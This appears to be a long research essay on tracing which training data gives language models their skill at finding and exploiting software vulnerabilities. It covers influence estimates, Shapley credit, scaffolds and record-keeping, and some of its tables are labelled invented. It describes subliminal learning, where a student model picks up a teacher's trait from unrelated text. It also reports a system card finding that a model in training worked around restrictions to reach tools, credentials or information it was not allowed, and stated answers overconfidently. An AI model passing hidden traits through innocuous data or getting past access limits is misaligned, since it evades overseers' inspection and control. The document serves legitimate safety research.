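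The models also relied less on each document when reasoning, after adjusting for the answer's length and predictability. Pages from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared among the most influential documents for reasoning about ten times as often as they would by chance, and other code appeared about twice as often. But both were also overrepresented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so code seems to have strong effects in both directions.

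In the larger model, the highest-ranked documents held a bigger share of the total positive influence for reasoning than for facts, which doesn't fit the picture of reasoning as a skill spread evenly over many sources. Ruis and colleagues suggest that this could be noise, since the top document for the most extreme question was unrelated to that question. They also suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorise it.

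They also consider the opposite explanation for their main finding, which is that reasoning depends on rare documents their sample missed. They think this is unlikely because the top-ranked documents were clearly relevant and because a model hardly needs rare documents to learn simple subtraction. That argument is convincing for arithmetic but would be weaker for an unusual hacking technique.

Some training experiments support the idea that models learn procedures separately from facts. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of data generated by simple algorithms improved particular reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) finds that such data can also improve later training on language, code and mathematics. These experiments show that procedures can transfer between subjects, but they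 used artificial sequences instead of web pages that explain a method, so they don't show that StackExchange taught Cohere's models to calculate slopes.

### What this would predict for finding vulnerabilities

Ruis and colleagues tested only short mathematical problems, so extending their findings to vulnerabilities is inference. If finding vulnerabilities works similarly, its factual parts should depend on documents that state the facts. For example, when a model correctly labels `save_name` as CWE-120, the most influential documents should include catalogue entries or articles that give that number.

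Tracing an unchecked length through forty functions should instead depend on many documents, each with a small effect, that show someone following data through a program. Many of them would be about ordinary debugging and might never mention security. The same documents should score highly for several overflows in unrelated programs, as the slope documents did for different pairs of points. This would fit Yadav and Wilson's finding that ordinary bug fixes helped most of their models repair vulnerabilities.

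Exploitation might depend more on rare documents. Suppose only 300 pages in Olmo 3's pretraining mix explained one way of getting past a browser's defences. A random sample of 2.5 billion tokens would contain about one in every 2,400 documents, so it would most likely include none of the 300. The estimates would give high scores to general programming pages and miss the pages that mattered most. Researchers could reduce this risk by adding all the security text they can find to the random sample.

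### How well the estimates match reality

Critics have long doubted that influence functions work for neural networks. Basu and colleagues found in 2021 that the estimates poorly matched the results of retraining, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. Bae and colleagues replied in 2022 that much of the mismatch arises because the formula assumes training has reached a single set of parameters with the lowest loss. Developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches the lowest loss, and many different sets of parameters might do equally well.

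For such a model, they argued, the formula instead approximates what would happen if the developer gave the document extra weight and adjusted the finished model, while penalising large changes to its parameters and predictions. EK-FAC's estimates match this result about as well as those of a much slower standard method, including on an 810-million-parameter language model.

This reply makes the estimates meaningful, but only as estimates of what would slightly change the finished model. A developer also wants to know how the model acquired a skill. Grosse and colleagues themselves expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex internal mechanisms. A document that helped a model learn to follow data through a program early in training might therefore get a low score at the end.

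Chang and colleagues describe a related problem with very common facts. The model may learn them early in training, after which documents stating them produce hardly any gradient. One such fact could be that `strcpy` ignores the size of its destination. The pages the model learned it from might score close to zero, even though the model couldn't find the flaw in `save_name` without it.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested the methods on cases where they knew the right answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about made-up facts, such as an invented function that always returns the same value, so the model could only have learned those facts from these documents. For each fact, they measured the share of documents about it that a method ranked at the top.

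The methods did worse when more documents taught the same fact. As the number rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the format of the questions reduced TRAK's score almost to zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. A keyword search did well throughout, because the invented functions had distinctive names. Security knowledge presents both difficulties, since thousands of pages explain buffer overflows and much harmless C code looks like vulnerable code.

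Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss used to calculate the gradients. With the standard loss, the gradient for each token includes a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives that token:

$$\nabla L_{\text{standard}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

If the model has learned a fact well and gives the key token a probability of 0.99, this factor makes the token's gradient 100 times smaller. Irrelevant words that are harder to predict then dominate the document's score. The researchers switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the scores by 35 to 72 percentage points. On another set of facts, changing the loss alone improved every method that they evaluated by retraining, by a factor of up to 4.9.

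This weakness might also affect the results of Ruis and colleagues. Their models could do the arithmetic reliably, so they probably gave the digits in a statement such as "7 − 4 = 3" a very high probability. Documents containing the answers to individual steps could therefore have ranked too low. The weakness would not explain why documents about slopes ranked so high. Recalculating the rankings with the newer loss would show how much of the contrast between facts and reasoning remains.

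Agreement on invented facts doesn't guarantee that deleting high-scoring documents will change a model's behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of deleting or reweighting data in language models. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* describes how Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the sources of toxic language in a model with 160 million parameters. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

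The same researchers did much better when they subtracted influence on harmless queries from the scores. They also discouraged the model from learning roughly 2% of the tokens, instead of deleting whole documents. Together, these changes reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters. Whole documents had been too large a unit, and the same problem would arise with a long forum thread that has one useful comment about `strcpy`.

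Retraining remains the most convincing check, but it takes a lot of computation, and *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers often test whether the scores are useful for some practical task instead. Ruis and colleagues ran a small retraining test, in which removing influential examples from a 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning data lowered its accuracy significantly more than removing the same number at random. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) applies a similar test to fine-tuned models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and observes that removing a few examples matters less as the dataset grows. Nobody appears to have run such a test on the pretraining data of a model anywhere near as large as the strongest ones.

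MAGIC's close agreement with retraining suggests that many of the failures come from the approximations, not from the idea of influence itself. But those approximations make it possible to search hundreds of millions of documents. For now, the rankings from large models seem good enough for choosing which data to test, but not for establishing on their own that a document mattered.

### Applying the method to security skills

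No published study appears to have used influence estimates to trace a language model's ability to find vulnerabilities. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) comes closest, but it deals with models that write insecure code. The training data that leads a model to write code that copies data without checking its length may be quite different from the data that helps it notice the missing check.

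Security skills are also awkward to express as a query. The formula requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the parameters, such as the probability of a particular piece of text, and whether a model finds a flaw after fifty commands doesn't change smoothly. Researchers could use the probability of one successful trajectory, but most of its tokens might be routine commands and program output. A better query might be the sentence in which the model identifies the missing length check, with everything before it as the prompt.

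Even then, the order of phrases in the training text might matter. Grosse and colleagues found that a passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Seed-Coder's commit exercises put the description of a problem before the code that repairs it, while a search for vulnerabilities starts with code and ends with a description of the problem. Influence estimates might therefore be low for fix commits in that format, and it would be hard to tell whether the model had learned little from them or the method had missed their effect.

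Using a small model to save money is risky for this skill. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that data influences models consistently across sizes, and the choice of tokens in the toxicity experiment carried over from a small model to larger ones. But Grosse and colleagues found very different passages for their smallest and largest models. A small model may also be unable to find vulnerabilities at all, and *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* notes that attribution is of limited use when a model scores close to chance.

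Post-training would need its own analysis, because Ruis et al. and Grosse et al. traced influence only to pretraining data, and reinforcement learning may have taught a model to test its guesses. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies attribution to this stage, using a simpler method that compares gradients without the Hessian. A training attempt gets a positive score if learning from it would also reduce the loss on a separate set of test examples. A developer could use these scores to compare capture-the-flag attempts with ordinary bug-fixing attempts.

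A first experiment could use an open model that can already find some flaws in unfamiliar code. Researchers would rank the documents from a late stage of its training by their estimated influence on several correct vulnerability reports, then repeat that stage three times from the same checkpoint. One run would leave out the top-ranked documents, another would leave out the same amount of text chosen by keyword search, and the third would leave out the same amount chosen at random. If the model trained without the top-ranked documents found clearly fewer flaws than the other two but was just as good at ordinary programming, the influence estimates would have identified data that mattered specifically for finding vulnerabilities.

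## Why credit for the skill is hard to divide among data sources

How much one data source adds to a model's skill at finding vulnerabilities can depend on which other sources are in the training data. A developer might therefore be unable to say how much of the skill came from fix commits and how much from security articles, even if it could retrain the model as often as it liked and measure every effect exactly.

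### Sources that overlap or depend on each other

A hypothetical model learns to find flaws from a collection of articles and a collection of fix commits. The table shows its success rate in two invented cases.

| Training data | Either collection is enough | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| Articles only | 80% | 0% |
| Fix commits only | 80% | 0% |
| Both | 80% | 80% |

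If either collection alone is enough to teach the skill, removing one doesn't change the score, so each gets zero credit even though the skill came entirely from the two of them. If the model needs both, removing either one lowers the score by 80 points, so the credits add up to 160 points for an 80-point skill.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, always add up to the right total. They start with no data, add the sources one at a time, and record how much each source raises the score when it arrives. They then average over every possible order. For $K$ sources, where $v$ is the model's score after training on a set of sources and $B$ is the set that arrived before source $i$, the credit is

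$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K!}\sum_{\text{all orders}} \big[v(B \text{ with } i) - v(B)\big]$$

Two collections can be added in two orders. If either is enough on its own, the one added first gets all 80 points. If the model needs both, the one added second gets all 80. Each collection comes first in one of the two orders, so each averages 40 points in both cases. *Data Shapley* (2019), which applied this method to training data, proves that no other formula meets its three conditions for a fair division.

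Giving each source 40 points may be fair, but it does little to help someone decide what to filter. The Shapley values are identical in the two cases, yet removing the articles would destroy the skill in one and leave it untouched in the other.

A third number, the interaction between the two sources, can distinguish the cases. Let $a$ be 1 if the training data includes the articles and 0 if not, and let $c$ be the same for the fix commits. The success rate is $80a + 80c - 80ac$ if either source is enough, and $80ac$ if the model needs both. The interaction is the coefficient of $ac$, which is negative when the sources overlap and positive when they depend on each other.

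The RedSage experiment provides the four results needed to calculate this for real security text. The average score on the nine outside tests was 80.8 with no added text, 82.7 with the web mixture, 84.5 with the curated text and 84.6 with both. Leaving out the web mixture therefore lowers the score by 0.1 points and leaving out the curated text lowers it by 1.9, which together account for only 2.0 of the 3.8 points gained. The Shapley values are 1.0 for the web mixture and 2.8 for the curated text. The interaction is −1.8, almost as large as the 1.9-point gain from the web mixture alone, so the web text added very little beyond what the curated text had already added. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

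With more sources, testing them one at a time can be misleading. Suppose that finding the flaw in `save_name` takes two pieces of knowledge. The model can learn how `strcpy` behaves from either a C manual or a forum, and how to follow data through a program from either debugging sessions or code reviews. Removing any one of the four sources leaves the skill intact, and so does removing both the manual and the debugging sessions. But removing both the manual and the forum eliminates the skill, because the model then has no source for how `strcpy` behaves.

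*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) studies patterns like this one. Written out in full, the success rate in the four-source example has nine terms, including one that involves all four sources. It can also be written as the product of two short expressions, one for each piece of knowledge. The paper's method looks for such compact forms, so it can learn interactions among many sources from relatively few training runs.

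Heidari and colleagues tested their method on an arithmetic task with 24 groups of training data, some interchangeable and some useful only together. They trained a separate model on each of 1,024 combinations of groups, out of about 16.8 million possible, and predicted the results of other combinations with 89% less error than a method that gives each group a fixed score. The advantage was smaller in a test where models learned facts. Fixed scores did reasonably well there, explaining 0.579 of the variation, compared with 0.668 for the new method. It is unclear which of the two tests a security skill would resemble.

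An exact Shapley calculation for $K$ sources takes $2^K-1$ pretrained models, according to *ShapleyLaw* (2026). Ten sources would take 1,023, far too many for a frontier model. *ShapleyLaw* instead estimates each source's contribution along a single training run. This takes much less computing but measures a different quantity, which is how much a source added given everything the model had already learned.

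The credit also depends on what counts as one source. When either the articles or the fix commits are enough, each gets 40 points. If someone then copies the fix commits to a second website, there are three interchangeable sources with 26.7 points each, and the fix commits' total rises to 53.3 without any new information. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects to this because a company could gain value by copying other people's data. Public code is full of copies, so this problem would arise constantly when credit for finding vulnerabilities is divided.

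### When the model learns from its own attempts

Training stages can depend on each other, just as collections of text can. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. In pretraining, problems in one setting had up to 20 steps, while problems in a rarer setting had only two. Reinforcement learning then used both settings equally, with problems of up to 20 steps.

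Reinforcement learning failed to teach the models to solve problems in the rare setting when that setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve even some of the 20-step problems. The models seem to have needed both the two-step examples and the reinforcement learning, much like the case where the model needs both collections. A small amount of writing about exploits might similarly prepare a model for later practice on capture-the-flag tasks. But 1% of this pretraining set was about 100 million tokens, and the experiment does not show whether the percentage or the number of tokens matters.

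Later training can also reduce a skill. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compares two models that different developers trained further from the same checkpoint. The checkpoint solved 19.68% of a set of capture-the-flag tasks, while one of the resulting models solved 23.40% and the other 4.79%. Dividing credit for the weaker model's score would give the checkpoint's training data more than 100% and the later training a negative share.

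Reinforcement learning makes credit harder to divide because the model learns mostly from text it generates itself. Suppose a model solves a capture-the-flag task, and training on that attempt improves the model. If researchers removed the attempt and repeated the training, the model might solve the task in a later attempt and learn much the same thing. Attempts can substitute for one another, as similar documents can, so to measure the task's contribution, researchers would have to remove the task itself or change how training scores it.

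*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a leave-one-out test for this kind of training. The test removes one recorded step from one update, then replays the rest of the training, with the changed model generating new attempts. Removing the step changes the model's parameters directly, and it also changes the data the model later collects and learns from. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some steps looked harmful when judged only by their immediate effect but helped in the long run.

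The effect through later data was surprisingly small. On two simulated robots, the estimates' correlations with the results of retraining were 0.192 and 0.218 with this effect included, and 0.191 and 0.218 without it. However, the comparison covered only two rounds of training. A model learning to write exploits might fail at a task for weeks before its first success gives it successful attempts to learn from, and the effect on later data could then be much larger. Correlations of about 0.2 also leave most of the variation unexplained.

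Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested attribution on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that he trained to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word. He introduced the association with ten examples, then used reinforcement learning with a bonus for some of the early attempts that contained the second word. In a slightly different version of the experiment, he removed the attempts that had earned the bonus and retrained the model. The behaviour became 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less common in three runs, while removing the same number of other attempts had no effect. The rewarded attempts therefore strengthened the behaviour, but in one run it still appeared about 65% of the time without them because of the ten examples.

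The usual attribution methods mostly detected large training updates. About 40% of the attempts they ranked highest had earned the bonus, compared with 9% for random guessing, but ranking attempts only by the size of the training update, with no information about the behaviour, did about as well. The bonus led to larger updates because of the training method, the same group comparison that OpenVul used. A model trained this way learns only from groups of attempts whose scores differ, and the bonus made scores differ.

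When Nautiyal scored each attempt separately and adjusted for how predictable its text was, the results changed from run to run. One method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three models, where 0.5 is guessing. On a fresh set of answers from the second model, the method's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53. When Nautiyal looked only at the tokens of the planted word, the signal was weak but consistent in all three runs, so tracing single tokens may work better than tracing whole attempts.

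This is one researcher's experiment on a small model, with a behaviour designed to be easy to trace, but the result still seems relevant to security training. Capture-the-flag tasks produce large updates when the model solves them half the time and none when it always or never solves them. An attribution method could therefore give high scores to tasks of medium difficulty, regardless of what they taught the model. Researchers could check for this by including cooking or spreadsheet tasks of the same difficulty and seeing whether they score as high.

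### Skills inherited from another model

When one model trains on another's output, a practice called distillation, the source of a skill may be in the other model's training data. VulnLLM-R and the Cyber-Zero models gained skill this way from text that was visibly about security. In subliminal learning, however, a model picks up a trait from text that has no apparent connection to that trait.

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

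1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed from teacher to student only when both came from the same starting model. They think this is because fine-tuning moves a student with the same initial parameters in a direction similar to the teacher's own change, so copying the teacher's choice of numbers can also bring over other behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) later reported that preferences did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models through number lists. A Qwen student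 trained on an OLMo teacher's lists named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) suggests that a shared starting model makes a large difference but is not strictly necessary. It tested many pairs of small models and compared each student with control students trained on lists from an unbiased teacher. When teacher and student started from the same model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did, with a median rise of 35.3 percentage points among those students. When the two models had different initial parameters and had read their pretraining data in a different order, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. But when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of from finished lists, pairs with the same starting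 model had no consistent advantage.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found it only when they trained a small add-on to the model, not when they trained all its parameters. The effect also mostly disappeared when they changed the standard instruction before each question. Tang and colleagues did find it when they trained all of a model's parameters, so the add-on is not essential, but their model was different and much smaller.

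In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher model could pass on a skill, counting letters, rather than a favourite animal. They trained the teacher until it counted correctly 95.2% of the time, then had it answer general requests. They removed any request or answer with words related to counting or spelling, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the remaining 11,000 requests and answers. The copy's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In a version of the experiment with a slightly different training method, a control student trained on the original model's answers to the same requests did not improve.

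The original model could already count letters some of the time, so the researchers also tested a completely new skill. They trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random parameters. A student model trained on unrelated text from the teacher explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next tokens. A student trained on the finished text learned to answer with four numbers, but they were useless as predictions.

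No such experiment appears to have tested the ability to find vulnerabilities. But suppose a company trains a specialist security model, then trains another copy of the same base model on the specialist's answers to everyday questions. If that copy became better at spotting the flaw in `save_name`, a search of its new training data would find nothing about C, buffers or security. Retraining without those answers would show that they mattered, but reading them would not explain why. To check whether the specialist's security training was responsible, the company would have to retrain on answers to the same questions from a model without that training, as Dubiński and colleagues did for letter counting.

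### How much of the skill comes from the scaffold

Some of a model's test score comes from the scaffold rather than from any training data. If a scaffold automatically runs `save_name` with a very long name and reports the crash, a model can find the overflow even if it hasn't learned that `strcpy` doesn't check the size of its destination.

*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. It has 60 tasks based on real C and C++ programs. In each one, the model has to write an input that makes the program take a particular branch, which is one of two paths the code can follow at a given point. This is only one part of finding a vulnerability, but it is important because a flaw that no input can reach is usually harmless. The models could also use a tool to check how close their input had come to reaching the branch.

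| Model | Solved with the Claude Code scaffold | Solved with the Terminus 2 scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 41.7% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 35.0% | 20.7% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 35.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 30.0% | 0.0% |

With no change to its training, GLM-5.2 solved four times as many tasks in one scaffold as in the other. Without the checking tool, the average for seven models using Claude Code fell from 36.4% to 19.3%.

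A scaffold would solve nothing without a model, so three quarters of GLM-5.2's skill can't be credited to Claude Code. The model and the scaffold depend on each other, as do two collections of training data that a model needs together. The scaffold's effect also varies by model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 look equally good with Claude Code, but with Terminus 2 one solves more than five times as many tasks as the other. Each model had one try per task, so small differences in the table may be chance.

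Repeated attempts can raise a score further. Carlini and colleagues found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw in a search of about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 in total. The successful run cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If each run had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a given flaw, a thousand independent runs would have a 63% chance of finding it at least once. Whether a model is judged able to find a flaw therefore depends partly on how many runs the budget allows.

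The model still matters when the scaffold stays the same. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Echo ran three models in one framework on the same three software projects. After removing duplicates and false alarms, Echo had 121 potential flaws. Only one was found by all three models, and 100 were each found by only one model. Some of this difference could be luck, since two runs of the same model would probably not find the same flaws either. Running each model twice would show how much of it is luck.

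An experiment that removes training data should therefore compare the models trained with and without that data in the same scaffold, and preferably repeat the comparison in another. A model trained without text about `strcpy` might do as well as the other model when the scaffold reports every crash, but much worse when it has to rely on reading the code.

### Sudden jumps in test scores

A test that counts only finished exploits can hide a long period of gradual learning, so the rise from two working Firefox exploits to 181 may not mean that the skill appeared suddenly. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and every step must work. If the model completes each step with probability $q$, it completes the exploit with probability $q^{20}$.

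| Chance of completing each step | Chance of completing all 20 |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model's chance of completing each step of an exploit could rise steadily from 70% to 80% while the model still seemed unable to write exploits. This also distorts how credit is divided among data sources. Data that raised the chance per step from 70% to 80% would get credit for adding about one percentage point to the overall success rate, while data that later raised it from 95% to 99% would get credit for 46. In relative terms, the earlier data contributed more, because it made success at each step 14% more likely, compared with 4% for the later data.

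Scores for partial success can reveal some of this hidden progress. In the SWE-Test tasks without the checking tool, the models solved only 19.3% on average, but their inputs reached the right function 62.6% of the time. They often got close but failed to work out the exact conditions for the final branch. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 caused many basic crashes but almost never produced a complete exploit. Allowing many attempts per task also helps reveal partial progress.

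The two Firefox results also come from different models, so comparing them reveals little about how fast the skill developed during training. To find out, Anthropic would have to test checkpoints of Mythos Preview from throughout its training, scoring partial progress over many attempts. If those scores rose smoothly, the jump would mostly be a result of counting only finished exploits, and data from the whole of training might have contributed. If they rose sharply soon after a new kind of data entered the mixture, that data would be a strong candidate for the cause.

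If a skill appears suddenly even when models get partial credit, testing its parts separately could explain why. Tang and colleagues did this for subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's preference. When teacher and student came from the same checkpoint, the effect stayed weak for much of pretraining and then rose sharply. Pairing teachers and students from different checkpoints showed that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one had developed separately. Multiplying a teacher score by a student score, with a small correction, explained at least 95% of the variation in their Pythia models. A developer could similarly give an early checkpoint a correct description of a flaw and ask it to write the exploit. If it succeeded, the missing ability was finding the flaw.

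Which data helps most may also change during training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found that scientific and technical text became more important later in pretraining, and cites earlier work in which general web text contributed more at the start. If the same is true of security, influence estimates made on a finished model would be even more likely to miss what the model learned early.

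Checkpoints alone would show when a skill improved but not why, because each stretch of training mixes many sources. The developer could return to the checkpoint just before the improvement and continue training from it twice, once with the suspected data and once with the same amount of other text. If the skill improved only in the run with the suspected data, that data caused the improvement at that point in training. The same data might have had no effect on an earlier checkpoint that couldn't yet track a length value from one function to the next.

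## What tracing would require from developers

To return to the checkpoint just before a skill improved, a developer must have saved that checkpoint, know which data the model was trained on next, and have tested the skill often enough to notice the improvement. Much of what tracing requires is ordinary record-keeping, but it has to begin before training does. Each of the three meanings of tracing requires different records.

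### What developers would have to keep

To look for a **match**, a developer needs a searchable index of everything the model trained on. OLMoTrace already searches such an index of 4.6 trillion tokens. The index should include the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning, or a search for a hacking technique will miss the records of where the model may have practised it most. For code, the developer also needs a search method that can find copies with changed names. The developer also has to keep a frozen index for each model. If the developer deletes a file after a copyright complaint and updates the only index, later searches will wrongly indicate that the model never trained on that file.

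To establish **influence**, the developer needs checkpoints, a log of the order in which the model read its data, and twin models trained without chosen data. A checkpoint from which training can restart must hold the parameters and, with the usual training method, two running averages for each, or about 12 bytes per parameter in all. For a model with a trillion parameters, one checkpoint would take up 12 terabytes. A hundred would take up 1,200 terabytes, less than half of the 3,200 that a TrackStar index of Olmo 3's pretraining text would need. The developer should also run security tests at each checkpoint, with credit for partial progress.

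**Provenance** needs a record for every source, and the useful details depend on the kind of data.

| Training data | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Web page or code file | Its address, the date of collection, the filters it passed, the training stage, and how many times the model read it |
| Text written by another model | The name and version of that model, the prompt, any documents in the prompt, and how the developer selected the answers |
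| Reinforcement-learning task | The task's author, the software it runs, the scoring rule, which version of the model made each attempt, and the score |

The prompts matter because a write-up can guide an attempt and then be left out of the finished record, as in CTF-Dojo. Keeping the original prompt would let someone trace a technique back to that write-up. If another company's model wrote the text, that company would also need to keep records for the technique to be traced further.

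### Measuring five kinds of data

A developer could sort its training data into general code, fix commits, CVE entries, security articles and capture-the-flag tasks, then measure what a model loses when each category is left out of training.

Even sorting the documents by kind is difficult. The commit that repairs `save_name` is both a fix commit and general code, and an article may quote all of it. If the developer removes the commit but keeps the article, the experiment will understate what the model learned from the commit. Each document therefore needs a label for every kind it belongs to, and near-copies need the same labels.

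The developer then trains seven small models. The first gets all the data, and the next four each lack one of the four security-related kinds. The sixth lacks half of the general code, because a model trained on none could hardly read C and would fail every test. The seventh is a control that lacks randomly chosen code equal in amount to the fix commits. The developer replaces the removed data with other text. To exclude capture-the-flag tasks, the developer must remove both the write-ups from pretraining and the exercises from reinforcement learning.

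The seven models then take the same tests of finding flaws in unfamiliar code, exploiting flaws that the test describes, and repairing ordinary bugs. These results are invented:

| Left out of training | Flaws found | Flaws exploited | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| Random code | 40% | 20% | 59% |
| Half of the general code | 27% | 11% | 41% |
| Fix commits | 31% | 17% | 50% |
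| CVE entries | 39% | 20% | 60% |
| Security articles | 37% | 13% | 60% |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 36% | 8% | 58% |

With results like these, a developer who wanted a model that finds flaws but rarely exploits them would leave out the capture-the-flag tasks. The model's exploitation score would fall from 20 points to 8, while its score for finding flaws would fall only from 40 to 36. Leaving out fix commits would be a poor choice, because it would lower the score for ordinary repairs by 10 points and the exploitation score by only 3.

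The CVE row could mean that CVE entries matter little, or only that they overlap with the articles. To find out which, the developer could train a model on every combination of the five kinds of data, which takes 32 models.

A common rule of thumb gives the computing for one training run:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

The costs below assume a processor that manages $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second and rents for $3 an hour.

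| Model | Tokens | Operations | One model | Seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 100 billion | $6 \times 10^{20}$ | $1,250 | $8,750 |
| 7 billion parameters | 1 trillion | $4.2 \times 10^{22}$ | $87,500 | $612,500 |
| 32 billion parameters | 5.9 trillion | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ | $2.4 million | $17 million |
| A frontier model | | $10^{26}$ | $208 million | $1.5 billion |

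At the smallest size, all 32 combinations with three random seeds each would cost about $120,000. These figures exclude staff, testing, post-training and data sorting, which could easily cost more than the computing. Still, a company that can pay for the last row of the table can pay for the first two many times over.

A developer could also save money by repeating only a late stage of training, though that would measure only what each kind of data adds at the end. Training the 32-billion-parameter model on its last 100 billion tokens would cost about $40,000 each time.

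### Whether small models predict large ones

The most direct evidence comes from *DataDecide* (2025), which trained models on 25 different collections of text, with up to 1 billion parameters, up to 100 billion tokens and three random seeds. When two collections were compared, results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which would produce the better large model about 80% of the time, where guessing would get 50%.

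That is useful but far from certain. At the same rate, a developer who ranked five kinds of data by importance would get about two of the ten pairs in the wrong order.

How small models are scored also matters. When the researchers scored them by the probability they gave to certain answers, rather than by the number they got right, they could predict results on several common tests at the 1-billion-parameter size more than 80% of the time, using 0.01% of the computing. Two of these tests, MBPP and HumanEval, cover Python programming. For security, a developer could measure the probability a small model gives to a correct description of the overflow in `save_name`, even if the model would never produce that description itself.

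Predictions would probably be worse for hacking skills, for several reasons. *DataDecide* compared whole collections with different sources and filters, while removing the CVE entries would change only a tiny part of one collection, and small differences are presumably harder to rank. The step from 150 million to 1 billion parameters is less than sevenfold, and the strongest models probably have far more than 1 billion. A 1-billion-parameter model would write almost no working exploits with or without capture-the-flag tasks in its training data, so every entry in the exploitation column might be zero.

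A small model might also rank the kinds of data correctly but understate how much each one matters, since filtering biology and medical text had a larger effect on bigger models. A developer could allow for this by running the experiment at three or four model sizes and publishing the trend. It could then predict the effect of removing capture-the-flag tasks from the training data of a 32-billion-parameter model, and train two such models to check. The check would cost about $5 million in computing, and a failed prediction would show that results from the smaller models shouldn't be relied on.

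### What developers publish now

The Opus 5 system card contains one paragraph about where the model's data came from. Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet, public and private datasets" and text generated by other models. Anthropic used classifiers to filter the data but does not say what they removed, so readers can't tell whether they removed exploit code. The Claude 4 card, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, was slightly more specific because it also listed material from data-labelling services, paid contractors, and users who had agreed to share their conversations.

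The Opus 5 card also has a section called "Training data review", which describes a search for bad behaviour in the model's reinforcement-learning attempts and does not provide the missing information. Anthropic used tools based on Opus 4.8 to summarise about one and a half million of these attempts, from thousands of task environments. Claude models read about 400 of them in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims. The clearest problem the review found was that Opus 5 stated answers more confidently than its reasoning justified.

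One of its lesser findings is that, in some attempts during training, the model worked around a restriction to reach tools, credentials or information it was not supposed to have. That is a little like practising an attack. Anthropic says it did not deliberately train the model on cyber tasks, but if any of those attempts earned a reward, training may have strengthened a skill that nobody meant to teach. Anthropic can evidently check whether they were rewarded, because it mentions that one unrelated example earned no reward.

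The same tools could count how many attempts involved finding a flaw or exploiting one, and how many of those earned a reward. Outsiders would learn much more from published counts than from a statement of what the company intended. Anthropic says that it generally tests several snapshots of a model during training for the most serious risks. If those tests cover exploitation, publishing the scores would be an easy first step towards showing when the skill appeared.

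Olmo 3's data, code and checkpoints are public, so a university could sort the data into the five kinds and run the experiment without asking the developer for access. The main obstacles would be money and the model's limited ability.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage from pretraining to post-training. Developers must list large public datasets and describe the data they scraped from the web, including the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. They must also name any model on the market that generated synthetic training data.

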